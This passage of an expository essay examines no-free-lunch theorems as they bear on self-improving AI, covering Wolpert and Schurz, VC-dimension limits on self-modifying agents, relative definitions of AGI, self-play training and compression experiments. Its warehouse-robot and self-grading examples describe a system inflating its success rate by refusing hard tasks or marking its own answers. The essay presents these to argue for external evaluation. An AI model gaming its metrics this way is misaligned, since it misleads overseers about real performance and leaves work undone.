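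Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, argues that meta-induction answers the theorem. Meta-induction beats inferior methods on uncountably many infinite sequences, but the uniform prior gives these sequences a total probability of zero. They don't affect the average, even though Schurz considers them the only worlds in which intelligent prediction can succeed. Over a short period, meta-induction may fall slightly behind the best method. Schurz accepts this because meta-induction does well in regular environments and avoids large losses in irregular ones.

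Wolpert accepts that such guarantees exist but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The theorems compare averages, while the guarantees concern the size of wins and losses on individual problems. The possible defence of cross-validation that he left open also concerns the size of these wins and losses. According to Wolpert, the usual Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method on these grounds. He adds that the guarantees are weak for actual science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise them after every observation.

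Wolpert also extends his argument about cross-validation to any procedure that chooses among methods. For each such procedure, he argues, there is a prior under which the opposite procedure beats chance and the original does not. Schurz agrees that such priors exist but replies that the optimality result covers only accessible methods. If the meta-inductive procedure has access to the opposite procedure's predictions, it can include them, and its success will approach that of the opposite procedure wherever the opposite procedure is best.

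The two also disagree about priors. Wolpert says that Schurz favours a prior that makes all frequencies of 1s equally likely, and that statistical physics contradicts this prior. Schurz denies endorsing it and adds that its supporters use it to describe degrees of belief rather than physical chances. Schurz also rejects Wolpert's average over all priors as another version of the uniform prior. This description of the average is correct, but Schurz illustrates it with a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely. That prior leads to Laplace's rule and so permits learning, which Wolpert's average does not.

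Neither Wolpert nor Schurz disputes the other's mathematics. Someone who has settled on a prior should choose by expected loss, as Wolpert says, and can ignore Schurz's guarantee. The guarantee is more useful to someone who has no good reason to choose a particular prior and wants to avoid doing much worse than the alternatives. Even then, it ensures only that they keep up with the available methods, so a self-improving system would still have to find better ones.

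## Limits proved for self-modifying systems under a fixed distribution

Two recent papers prove limits for self-modifying or general systems without averaging over every possible problem. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that rewrites itself can still learn reliably. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means anything before someone specifies the tasks. In both papers, the examples or tasks come from a distribution that the system cannot influence.

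### Learning from an unknown distribution

Wang and colleagues assume that every example is drawn independently from a single fixed distribution D, which the system doesn't know. In the oatmeal example, D would determine how often each kind of bowl turns up and how likely that kind is to be tasty. The system's goals may depend on its surroundings, such as the available computing power, but nothing the system does affects D.

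A class of rules is distribution-free learnable if some learner can meet any chosen tolerance and probability with a number of examples that is enough for every distribution D. For example, if the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the probability is 95%, the learner must name, before D is picked, a number of examples that gives it at least a 95% chance of coming within 5 points of the best rule in the class.

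Whether this is possible depends on the capacity of the class, which Wang and colleagues measure by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules "tasty below some temperature" has VC dimension 1, because these rules can give a single bowl either label but cannot label the colder of two bowls bad and the warmer one tasty. If the rules instead label a bowl tasty when some polynomial of degree k in the temperature is positive, the VC dimension is k + 1, because such a polynomial changes sign at most k times.

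Suppose a class has VC dimension K and a learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on m examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error then exceeds that of the best rule by at most about

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. K takes the place of ln |F| in the earlier bound for empirical risk minimization. Temperature thresholds have K = 1, which is why a few dozen bowls were enough to learn one.

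### A limit on the reachable models

Wang and colleagues describe a system that can change its learning algorithm, its representation, its architecture, the machine it runs on and the way it selects changes. It makes a change only when it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility, a measure of how well it meets its goals. This rule follows the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

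The revised paper, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It proves that distribution-free learnability survives self-modification if and only if the set of all rules in all the classes the system could reach has a finite VC dimension. The 2025 version capped the VC dimension of each class separately, which is not enough. For example, a class with a single rule has VC dimension 0, but a system that can swap its rule for any other could end up with any rule.

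The proof has two halves.

1. If the combined set has a finite VC dimension, the bound above applies to the whole set at once. It therefore covers whichever model the system ends up with.
2. If the VC dimension is infinite, pick any number of examples m. The reachable rules can label some set of 2m cases in every possible way. Make these cases equally common. By the textbook argument of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 under some labelling. One of the reachable rules matches that labelling perfectly, so m examples are not enough.

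The second half is a no-free-lunch argument confined to 2m cases. Like the textbook theorem, it needs only one bad labelling for each m, even if that labelling is improbable.

The theorem also compares the learner with the best reachable rule, and this standard rises as the system adds rules. Losing distribution-free learnability therefore doesn't have to make predictions worse. Suppose a system compares 1,000 versions of itself, including the original and some with enormous capacity, by testing the rule each has learned on 10,000 cases that played no part in building them. By the bound used for cross-validation, the rule that does best on this test has, on average, an error within 2 percentage points of the lowest among the 1,000, regardless of the versions' capacity.

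In 2025, Wang and colleagues also proved that self-modification can turn a learnable problem into an unlearnable one. Their system receives a bonus for capacity, so it keeps choosing larger classes. The proof shows that a badly chosen objective can remove a guarantee of learnability, but it is no evidence that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions would behave the same way. Wang and colleagues correctly add that a system without the bonus can also make a learnable problem unlearnable if nothing prevents changes that increase capacity.

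Finite memory also limits what a system can learn. A machine with a fixed number N of internal states can finish training with at most N different rules, so it cannot learn the class of thresholds on the whole numbers to arbitrary accuracy, even though this class has VC dimension 1.

### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept a change only if it passes two tests:

- **Validation:** the error on held-out examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
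- **Capacity:** the new model must belong to a reference set, chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

The margin ε must be large enough that, with high probability, the held-out error of every rule in the reference set is within ε of its true error. The guaranteed improvement is τ. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point. A model with a held-out error of 20% can then be replaced only by one with 15% or less. The old model's true error is at least 18% and the new model's is at most 17%, so the true error falls by at least 1 point.

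Because ε covers the whole reference set, the system can reuse the same held-out examples even when earlier test results influence later changes. The comparison of 1,000 versions, by contrast, needed cases that had not influenced how those versions were built.

Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so the process must end. If the true error starts at 20%, the best rule in the reference set has an error of 5%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the system can make at most 15 changes. But this limit applies to a single task with a fixed reference set. Wang and colleagues suggest raising K as data accumulate, which in their view permits "unbounded absolute improvement". In their revision, they add that this gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data, not one guarantee for the whole process. They also require that the system either cannot rewrite the gate or preserves the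 capacity limit whenever it does.

In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a system that could raise the degree of a polynomial model step by step, up to 30. They trained it on 150 examples, with 35% of the labels flipped at random. With the two gates, the system's error on new cases was 35.0%. A comparison system that accepted any increase in capacity that did not raise its training error had an error of 40.9%. The comparison system lacked both gates, so the result does not show how much the capacity limit adds to ordinary testing on held-out data.

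The theoretical margin would also have been too large to use at this scale. With K = 31, 60 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root formula gives a margin of 75 percentage points, so no change could pass. Wang and colleagues instead set the constant in the bound to 0.10, a practical choice that the theorem does not justify.

### What a good bias changes

Suppose a system considers every rule that a computer program of any length can express. This set of rules has infinite VC dimension, so by the theorem it is not distribution-free learnable. Now suppose the system always chooses the shortest program that fits its training data, and the true rule has a program of at most 100 bits.

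1. The true program fits the data, so the system chooses a program no longer than 100 bits. There are fewer than 2<sup>101</sup> of these.
2. A rule with a true error above 1% fits 10,000 independent examples with a probability of less than 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.
3. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of choosing such a rule is less than one in ten trillion.

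So 10,000 examples are almost certain to reduce the error to 1% or less, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The system does not need to know in advance that the true rule is short. If the rule takes a million bits, the same calculation does not guarantee that accuracy until the system has about 70 million examples. With unlimited capacity, no single number of examples is enough for every rule, but the system can still learn the rules that suit its bias. No general procedure can find the shortest program, but Wang and colleagues' theorem does not account for running time either.

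Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a single oversized model may generalize well, but they argue that a system that expands its capacity over hundreds of changes accumulates risk "that no implicit bias can rescue". The theorem does not prove this, because it does not determine how likely the bad distributions are. The shortest-program learner has unlimited capacity from the start, yet its bias is enough for it to generalize whenever the true rule is short enough for the available data.

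The guarantees for limited capacity hold for every distribution, including structured ones. The negative half of the theorem is a worst-case result, so if the real distribution is structured, it does not imply that a system with unlimited capacity will fail.

If the system's actions change the distribution, the positive guarantees no longer apply. A route planner might pass both gates on last month's traffic data, then send so many drivers down one side street that its new routes are slower than the old ones. The negative result does not automatically apply either, because its proof assumes that the system's actions don't change the bad distribution.

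### Generality relative to tasks and a budget

Majumdar defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a distribution μ over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget B. The budget limits computation, memory, examples, time and the use of tools. An agent's average score is

G<sub>μ</sub>(A; B) = E<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ, A; B)]

where Π(τ, A; B) is the score of agent A on task τ within the budget, here between 0 and 1. To count as generally intelligent, an agent must also satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a set score on a random task with probability at least 1 − δ. Others require it to benefit from practice on earlier tasks, handle combinations of tasks and judge its own chances of success accurately.

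Naming the budget removes part of the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun, since Hassabis assumed ample resources and LeCun did not.

Majumdar uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against defining AGI as the ability to learn any task from data. If every target function counts equally, all learners perform equally well on average, so anyone who claims that a learner is general must assume a structured distribution. This rejects premise 2, which equates general ability with the equal-weight average. But Majumdar also infers that an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do poorly on the complementary ones. The theorem does not require this, because the losses can be spread over so many tasks that each loss is too small to notice, as they were for the predictor with a list of a million sequences.

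The formal proof that generality is relative to the task distribution does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorem. An agent that scores well on one task and badly on another can pass under a distribution concentrated on the first task and fail under one concentrated on the second. One agent can still be at least as good as another under every distribution. For example, a system that becomes faster may finish more tasks within the same budget and do no worse on any of them.

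Another theorem, which Majumdar titles "No Distribution-Independent AGI", shows that an agent's lowest average score under any distribution over a finite family of tasks is its score on the worst task. The title overstates the result, because an agent that scored at least 0.8 on every task would average at least 0.8 under every distribution.

Majumdar also bounds how misleading practice scores can be. If an agent adapts to n practice tasks drawn independently from μ, the expected difference between its average on those tasks and its true average is at most

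√(2I / n)

Here I is the mutual information between the adapted agent and the practice tasks, roughly how much could be learned from the agent about which tasks it practised on. With I = 50 nats (about 72 bits) and 10,000 tasks, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Majumdar interprets this as a limit on transfer between tasks, but it limits only the error in measuring performance. An agent that learns one simple, widely useful trick may have a small I and still improve greatly on new tasks.

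### Small shifts and cliff sets

Majumdar defines a cliff set as a set of tasks on which an agent fails and which arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution can reach. Majumdar measures a shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks. Majumdar proves that if an agent fails on at least one task, then for every η greater than the permitted failure rate δ, the agent violates the breadth axiom under some distribution within distance η of μ.

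The proof replaces a share η of the tasks with one that the agent fails. Suppose the axiom permits a 5% failure rate and the agent currently fails on 1% of tasks. Replacing 6% of the tasks raises the failure rate to 0.94 × 1% + 6%, or about 6.9%.

The theorem requires a shift larger than δ, although Majumdar claims in the abstract that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy generality. In this example, a shift of less than 4 percentage points cannot break the axiom, because it changes the probability of failure by less than 4 points. Only an agent already at the 5% limit would break the axiom after an arbitrarily small shift.

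The average score has no such abrupt drop. If an agent averages 0.90 and someone replaces a random 1% of its tasks with ones on which it scores zero, its average falls only to 0.891. Majumdar's theorem on universal robustness has a similar flaw. Its proof treats harm to any positive share of tasks as a violation of the robustness axiom, although the axiom permits some failures, so the proof works only when the permitted failure rate is zero.

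Total variation does not capture a more serious kind of fragility. Suppose every task has a slightly reworded version that the agent fails. Replacing all the tasks with these versions is the largest possible shift in total variation, but a small one if distance depends on how much the wording changes. The agent could go from succeeding at nearly everything to failing at everything. Majumdar mentions distances like the second one, but the theorem does not use them. Researchers have to test whether an agent's failures lie this close to its successes.

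### Whether relativity is a limit

Majumdar's relativity is mostly a requirement to name the distribution and the budget, much as a fair rating of a car's fuel consumption has to name a standard route. Engineers can still build cars that use less fuel on almost every road. General self-improvement fits easily within this framework as a series of changes that raise the average score under a distribution covering a wide range of tasks. Majumdar also says the framework is not an argument against progress in AI, but calls AGI timelines "category errors". A forecast that specifies its tasks, scoring, thresholds and budget would avoid that objection.

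Improvement is relative to a distribution of tasks, which becomes a practical limit when two plausible distributions rank successive versions of a system differently. Suppose one version scores 0.9 on programming and 0.5 on planning, and its successor scores 0.5 on programming and 0.9 on planning. The successor is better only if planning makes up more than half of the tasks. Someone who doesn't know the proportions cannot tell whether the change was an improvement.

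Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is generally intelligent, and concludes that self-improvement cannot rely on such a test. This conclusion rests on Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs' behaviour, rather than on the distribution of tasks. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a related result for judging proposed changes, but show that guarantees about the test score are still possible when a system runs bounded tests on a finite number of proposals. Much practical work does not try to certify improvements perfectly. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator.

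In a structured world, generality is still relative to a task distribution, and a large enough shift towards tasks the system fails can still violate the breadth axiom. But learners no longer have to perform equally well on average, so the no-free-lunch part of Majumdar's argument does not limit what a system can achieve there.

Majumdar allows the distribution to drift over time and applies the definition separately at each moment, but does not model drift that the agent causes. If the agent's actions change its tasks, its average score can rise without any gain in skill. Suppose it scores 0.9 on routine tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, and a quarter of its tasks are hard. Its average is 0.8, but rises to 0.9 if it starts turning away the hard tasks. The average can also fall while the agent improves. If its scores rise to 0.95 on routine tasks and 0.6 on hard ones, people may bring it more hard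 tasks. Once three-quarters of its tasks are hard, its average is about 0.69.

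## Systems that change which problems they face

Wang and colleagues assume that a system cannot influence which tasks it faces, and so does Majumdar. Nearly thirty years earlier, Wolpert and Macready proved a theorem about problems that change during a search, but those changes also do not depend on what the searcher does.

### Problems that change by themselves

In their Theorem 2, a search begins with an objective function f<sub>1</sub>, which determines the first score. Before each later query, a rule turns the current function into the next one:

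f<sub>i+1</sub> = T<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub>)

The rule can differ from step to step. It takes account of the current function and the step number, but not of the algorithm's queries. The theorem keeps f<sub>1</sub> fixed and adds up over all possible rules T. For any two algorithms a and b,

Σ<sub>T</sub> P(y | f<sub>1</sub>, T, m, a) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(y | f<sub>1</sub>, T, m, b)

Here y leaves out the first score. Since f<sub>1</sub> is fixed, an algorithm that happens to start at a good candidate is better at the first query.

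The later scores tie because, if T<sub>1</sub> is equally likely to be any one-to-one rule, f<sub>2</sub> is equally likely to be any function, whatever f<sub>1</sub> was. The same holds at every later step, so each new score is equally likely to be any value, whatever the earlier scores were. The theorem also holds if one scores every candidate by the final function instead of the function in force when the algorithm queried it. Wolpert and Macready suggest using the final function for candidates that stay in use for a long time, such as a delivery route that drivers still follow after the traffic has changed.

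Wolpert and Macready exclude rules that are not one-to-one because these could narrow the problems to ones that favour some algorithms. In the three-position radio example, a one-to-one rule only shuffles the eight functions, so if they were equally likely before the change, they are equally likely after it. But suppose the transmitters move overnight so that all clear signals end up at the highest positions. Then 001, 010 and 100 all become 001, and 011, 101 and 110 all become 011. Position 3 is now clear with probability 7/8 and position 1 with probability 1/8, although each had probability 1/2 the day before.

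Even a one-to-one change can favour some algorithms if it is always the same change. In Wolpert and Macready's example, every score moves up one position after each query, and the last score moves to the first position. An algorithm that also moves up one position each time keeps getting the same score. In the radio example, a listener who wants as many clear signals as possible should therefore move along with a clear signal and jump away from noise. Over the eight starting functions, a listener who follows this rule hears an average of 1.25 clear signals in two queries, compared with 0.75 under the opposite rule. Because the shift gives each signal a new number, the listener can return to the same signal without breaking the ban on repeated queries.

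### Three kinds of influence

A system that acts in the world can influence its problems in at least three ways:

- **Choosing training questions.** The system decides which examples to learn from, but has no say over the cases that count towards its score.
- **Changing the problems that count.** The system's actions make some problems more common and others rarer.
- **Choosing the problems and the standard.** The system also decides what counts as a good answer.

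When a learner asks for the label of a case it has chosen, learning theorists call the request a membership query. In 1996 Wolpert discussed what the no-free-lunch theorems imply for algorithms that make such queries. In a later statement of the theorems, Wolpert assumes that the labels in the training set do not depend on the values at unseen cases. A learner that picks its own questions does not violate this assumption, because it can base each question only on answers it already has. Suppose the oatmeal eater chooses six of the eight kinds of bowl one at a time, using the verdicts so far to choose the next. The four possible labellings of the other two kinds are still equally likely, so every prediction has an average error of 1/2.

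The result changes if someone who knows the answers picks the examples. Suppose the cook knows all eight labels and holds back two bad kinds whenever there are at least two. An eater who knows this habit and predicts "bad" for both missing kinds has an average error of about 2%, because the examples now carry information about the kinds the cook left out.

A learner that can choose its questions can learn much faster when the problem has structure. In the earlier example of a bowl that is tasty below some unknown temperature, 37 random bowls were enough to get the error down to 10% with 95% probability. If temperatures are spread evenly over a known range, an eater who can order a bowl at any temperature needs only three. Each bowl halves the interval that contains the threshold, and guessing the middle of what is left gives an error of at most 1/16. But halving works only because there is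 a single threshold. The eater still needs a bias to learn at all, in this case the assumption of a single threshold, and choosing questions doesn't supply it.

### Changing the mix of problems

A system that changes which problems it faces breaks the assumption that the distribution of problems is fixed. In the inner-product formula for the expected score, P(f) becomes P(f | a), the probability of meeting problem f when the system runs algorithm a.

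Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds on 90% of type A tasks and 20% of type B tasks. Its overall success rate is 55% on an even mix and 76% if 80% of the tasks are type A. The robot can move from one mix to the other in more than one way without any change to its algorithm.

| What the robot does | Type A tasks | Type B tasks | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 200 tasks as they come | 100 | 100 | 110 | 0.55 |
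| Turns 60 type B tasks into type A | 160 | 40 | 152 | 0.76 |
| Refuses 75 type B tasks | 100 | 25 | 95 | 0.76 |

A robot might turn type B tasks into type A by sticking readable labels on the boxes it tends to confuse. The warehouse then completes 42 more tasks. If the robot refuses tasks instead, the warehouse completes 15 fewer, but the success rate is the same as with the labels. So a rising success rate doesn't show whether anyone is better off unless one also counts the tasks that are no longer attempted.

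In both cases the robot would still score 0.55 on an even mix. It has changed its surroundings and not itself, so this is not general self-improvement as defined earlier. But a system can achieve much more without becoming more general, so a proof that general ability cannot rise would not show a limit on what the system can achieve. People do this too. Cars are nearly useless in a swamp, but road builders have made that matter less by paving a great deal of ground.

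A system that chooses its own problems and marks its own answers can get a perfect score without achieving anything. It can ask itself a thousand times what two plus two is, or accept every answer as correct. No theorem prevents this, and the score doesn't measure the system's ability. To find out whether the system has improved, someone else has to set the problems and the marking rules, and keep both the same before and after the supposed improvement.

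### Free lunches in self-play

Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), found that algorithms for self-play can differ in performance even when every possible problem counts equally. In self-play, several players practise together to train one of them as a champion, who then meets an opponent outside their control. A checkers program can train this way. The method combines a rule for choosing the practice games with a rule for choosing the champion. Wolpert and Macready score the champion by its worst result against any reply an opponent could make.

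Theorem 1 requires the performance measure to depend only on the recorded scores. That condition fails here because the champion's worst result may come in a game that nobody has played yet.

The smallest case has two candidates and two opponents. Each of the four possible games is a win (1) or a loss (0) for the candidate, and all 16 tables of results are equally likely. A candidate scores 1 if it beats both opponents and 0 otherwise. Before any practice, each candidate has a 1/4 chance of scoring 1. The first candidate then plays one game. One rule keeps it if it wins and drops it if it loses, and another does the opposite.

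| Result of the game | Expected score, keeping winners | Expected score, keeping losers |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/2 (first candidate) | 1/4 (second candidate) |
| Loss | 1/4 (second candidate) | 0 (first candidate) |
| Average | 3/8 | 1/8 |

A candidate that has won one game needs only one more win to score 1, while a candidate that has lost can no longer reach that score. Keeping winners succeeds on six of the 16 tables, compared with two for keeping losers.

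Keeping the winner can still be the worse choice on a particular table, since the first candidate may win the practice game and lose the other one while the second would have won both. This cannot happen if both candidates play one practice game against the same opponent and both rules pick the first candidate when the results are equal. When the results differ, the loser scores 0, so keeping the winner is never worse on any of the 16 tables. The averages are again 3/8 and 1/8. Wolpert and Macready's own example has the same form, with payoffs of 1/2 and 1. After one move has earned 1/2 and the other 1 against the same reply, their expected worst payoffs are 1/2 and 3/4.

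The choice of practice games matters as well. If the first candidate plays both opponents and becomes champion only if it beats both, the average rises from 3/8 to 7/16. Wolpert and Macready compare the same two strategies in larger games, where payoffs can be any value from 0 to 1. With ten moves, ten replies to each and ten practice games, their formulas give an average worst payoff of 0.123 for trying all ten replies to one move, and 0.100 for trying one reply to each move. A player with no practice gets 0.091. Trying all the replies to one move is better on average for every size of game, but it does at least as well on only 62% to 74% of payoff functions, depending on the size.

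These gains come from memory. If every table of results is equally likely, a player's result against one opponent gives no information about its result against another. Suppose each of the two candidates has played one practice game against the same opponent, and the final match is against the other opponent only. Each candidate then wins with probability 1/2, whatever happened in practice. The practice games helped earlier because they also counted toward the final score, just as remembered labels lower a learner's overall error but not its error on unseen cases. A self-improving system can still use this memory, since dropping a strategy with a known weakness is often worthwhile.

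The effect does not require a perfect opponent. Wolpert and Macready repeated their small example with opponents who know only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the payoffs. Weaker opponents raise the expected payoff of both moves, but the better choice stays ahead by 1/4 each time. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2008) later presented another free lunch. It analyses coevolutionary algorithms by the solution concept they implement, which is roughly what counts as a solution.

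Mutual influence alone is not enough for a free lunch. Wolpert and Macready also model species that evolve in response to each other, with f determining how population sizes change, given the current sizes and what each species does. There is no champion and no final match, so each species' score depends only on what has already happened to it. If the same situation never recurs, which they consider a reasonable approximation in biology, all sets of strategies have the same average score over all f.

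### Averaging over the world's responses

The result for species suggests an objection to the idea that a system can escape the theorems by changing which problems it faces. The system doesn't know in advance how the world will respond to its actions. If every possible response counts equally, actions that improve the mix of problems and actions that worsen it should cancel out.

For a single choice of algorithm, all algorithms tie if every way in which P(f | a) could depend on the algorithm counts equally. Every problem then has the same mean probability whichever algorithm runs, so Theorem 1 applies. This is Wolpert's average over priors, applied to each algorithm separately. Such a broad average would also make the one-to-one requirement in Theorem 2 unnecessary, because a rule picked at random from all rules, one-to-one or not, is equally likely to turn f<sub>1</sub> into any function.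 Wolpert and Macready included the requirement to guard against particular rules that narrow the problems, and an equal average over all rules hides the effect of any one of them.

So a system's ability to change its problems is not enough reason to expect better results from it. The system also needs information about what its actions do, or a way to get that information.

Under fairly weak conditions, a system can learn which problems its actions lead to. Suppose the warehouse robot pulls one of two levers before each of ten tasks. Each lever brings either only type A tasks or only type B tasks. The robot does not know which, and all four combinations are equally likely. One policy starts with the left lever, keeps it if it brings a type A task, and otherwise uses the right lever for the other nine tasks. The opposite policy keeps the left lever only if it brings a type B task.

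| Policy | Type A tasks if each lever's effect lasts | Type A tasks if every pull has a new random effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the left lever | 5 | 5 |
| Keep the left lever if it brings type A | 7.25 | 5 |
| Keep the left lever if it brings type B | 2.75 | 5 |

With 7.25 type A tasks out of ten, the robot succeeds on about 71% of its tasks, compared with 55% if it always pulls the left lever. The robot starts with no knowledge of what the levers do, and weighting the four combinations equally does not restore the tie. The tie returns only if past effects give no information about future ones, as in the right-hand column.

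A defender can restore the tie by adding worlds in which the left lever reverses its effect after the first pull. In those worlds, the sensible policy gets 2.75 type A tasks and the opposite policy gets 7.25. If lasting and reversing effects are equally likely, both policies average 5. This argument has the same weakness as Wolpert's reply about priors, since nobody has given a reason to think that the two are equally likely. The robot's designers cannot prove that lasting effects are more likely, because Hume's problem of induction applies to actions too.

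Wolpert and Macready's theorem does not cover rules T that stay the same over time, but many of these rules would be of no use to a learner. A radio with a thousand positions has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible functions. If the rule gave each function its own arbitrary successor, the system would practically never meet the same function twice, and seeing one change would not help it predict the next. The robot could learn from its first pull because the lever had the same effect whatever task came before. Influence over problems is useful to the extent that actions have similar effects in different situations.

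The objection also fails for self-play, but for a different reason. Each of the 16 tables is one way the two opponents could respond to the two candidates, so the comparison of 3/8 with 1/8 already gives every response the same weight. The difference remains because the final score includes a game the system has already seen.

### A model that sets its own tasks

AI developers now train language models on tasks that the models propose themselves. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a method in which a single model proposes tasks and tries to solve them. As proposer, it is rewarded for tasks that are hard but learnable, and as solver, for correct answers. The two roles together determine how the mix of training tasks changes, so it depends on the learner, contrary to the fixed-distribution assumption.

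The model proposes tasks, but an environment checks each one and supplies the correct solution. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the tasks in the first implementation are about computer code, such as predicting what a short program prints. The computer can run the program to get the answer, so the model cannot raise its reward by accepting its own mistakes. It could still drift towards a narrow kind of puzzle that it is good at learning, and its training rewards alone would not show whether anything it learned is useful elsewhere.

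*SPICE* (2025) used fixed outside tests to check this. It also trains the model by self-play, but the tasks are based on a large collection of documents. After training, the model answered standard test questions it had no part in choosing, without further training for those tests. The mathematics tests ranged from school problems to olympiad problems. The general tests included GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions designed to resist memorization, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines with questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. The graders compared the model's final answer or chosen letter with an existing answer key.

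*SPICE* reports that this training improves reasoning. The test questions and answer key stayed the same, so the improvement cannot come from an easier mix of problems or lenient marking, as it could for the warehouse robot. It is equivalent to a higher score on the even mix. If the answers to unseen test questions were independent of everything in training, the model would still be guessing after practice on self-made tasks, with a one-in-four chance on a four-option question. So the self-made tasks must have something in common with the outside ones, unless some of the documents contained the test answers. The tests resist memorization and web searches, which makes such leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

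*Absolute Zero* and *SPICE* both start with a model already trained on a great deal of human writing, and *SPICE* adds documents. *Absolute Zero* uses no outside data during self-play, so by Ebtekar and colleagues' measure its practice creates almost no new information about future data, though it can still bring a real model closer to the ideal learner.

It is harder to tell whether self-play gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* examines this question for the *Absolute Zero* method, using two small coding models. Most of the mathematics scores in *SPICE* count a single attempt per question, in which the model always takes the most likely next step. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 25% to 50% per random attempt. Given ten attempts, the original model would already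 have solved it 94% of the time. Greater reliability helps anyone who uses the model, but to detect a new ability, a researcher has to look for problems that the original model fails to solve even after a very large number of attempts.

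## What experiments show about structure and breadth

The theorems don't establish how much real problems have in common, so this has to be tested by experiment. The self-made and outside tasks in *SPICE* seem to have something in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data share simple patterns and whether neural networks favour them.

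### Compressing the labels of real datasets

A model that assigns probabilities to labels can also compress them, because a label with probability p takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits to store. For someone who already has the inputs, the full cost of the labels is

bits for the labels + bits for the trained network + bits for the decoding program

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels in two equally common classes, so a plain list takes 100,000 bits. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels take about 15,200 bits. The decoding program that Goldblum and colleagues used takes about 20,000 more. If the network takes another 20,000, the saving is about 44,800 bits. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the labels can be shortened by k bits is at most 2<sup>1−k</sup>, which here is less than 2<sup>−44,000</sup>.

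Goldblum and colleagues found large savings of this kind on most of the tables they tried and on two collections of small photographs. They made all classes equally common in the tables so that a network could not save bits just by learning which label was most common. They also compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, the same method compressed it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the structure was in its order.

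These results rule out the uniform prior for the data tested. Wolpert replies that this alone favours no method, so answering him also requires showing that a single bias suits many different datasets.

### One bias on unrelated data

Convolutional networks, which engineers designed for photographs, look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Goldblum and colleagues gave such a network tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages. They turned each row into an image with a pixel for each feature, so it meant nothing for two pixels to be neighbours. The network still predicted the labels well. With probability 1 − δ, its error on new cases is at most

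training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where K is roughly the number of bits that describe the trained network and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the second term is about 6 percentage points at 99% confidence. On the tables, the bound came close to the error that the networks actually made. A preference for short descriptions therefore explains most of their success, although an image network need not be the best choice for a table.

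Language models have a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned the sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with the length of their shortest formula.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested versions of the earlier GPT-2 whose parameters were still random. They measured the complexity of a 100-bit sequence by the length of the shortest block that reproduces it when repeated. Sequences from coin tosses averaged 98.4, those from untrained GPT-2 models 98.0, and those from trained models between 46 and 61, depending on the model's size. The untrained models' preference is too consistent to be chance, but it is slight at this length. Most of the preference came from training on text, much as selection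 amplified a rare type of creature in the earlier model of evolution.

### The price of choosing and combining models

Goldblum and colleagues argue that in a world with structure, a program can pick a method for each problem without a human expert. Suppose it tests 100 million models on 20,000 validation cases and keeps the best. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new cases exceeds its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points. (Their own formula gives 2.4.) This is the cross-validation guarantee on a much larger scale, with the same limits. The calculation also does not account for the computation needed to train 100 million models.

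They measured the disadvantage of generality more directly by combining a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT. A penalty favoured the small network unless the large one fitted the data better. The table shows accuracy on two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on the much larger ImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
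| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| The two combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matches the better network on two collections and falls 3.2 points short of it on CIFAR-100. When Goldblum and colleagues replaced ViT with another large network, Swin, the gap on CIFAR-100 disappeared, but the combination fell 0.4 points short of Swin on ImageNet. These losses in accuracy are small, but the combination has to run both networks, so it uses more computation than either specialist.

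### One model for many tables

Since then, the clearest evidence of shared structure has come from tables, such as hospital records with a row for each patient and one column to predict. For two decades, the best methods built a new set of decision trees for every table. A tabular foundation model instead trains once, on millions of tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters.

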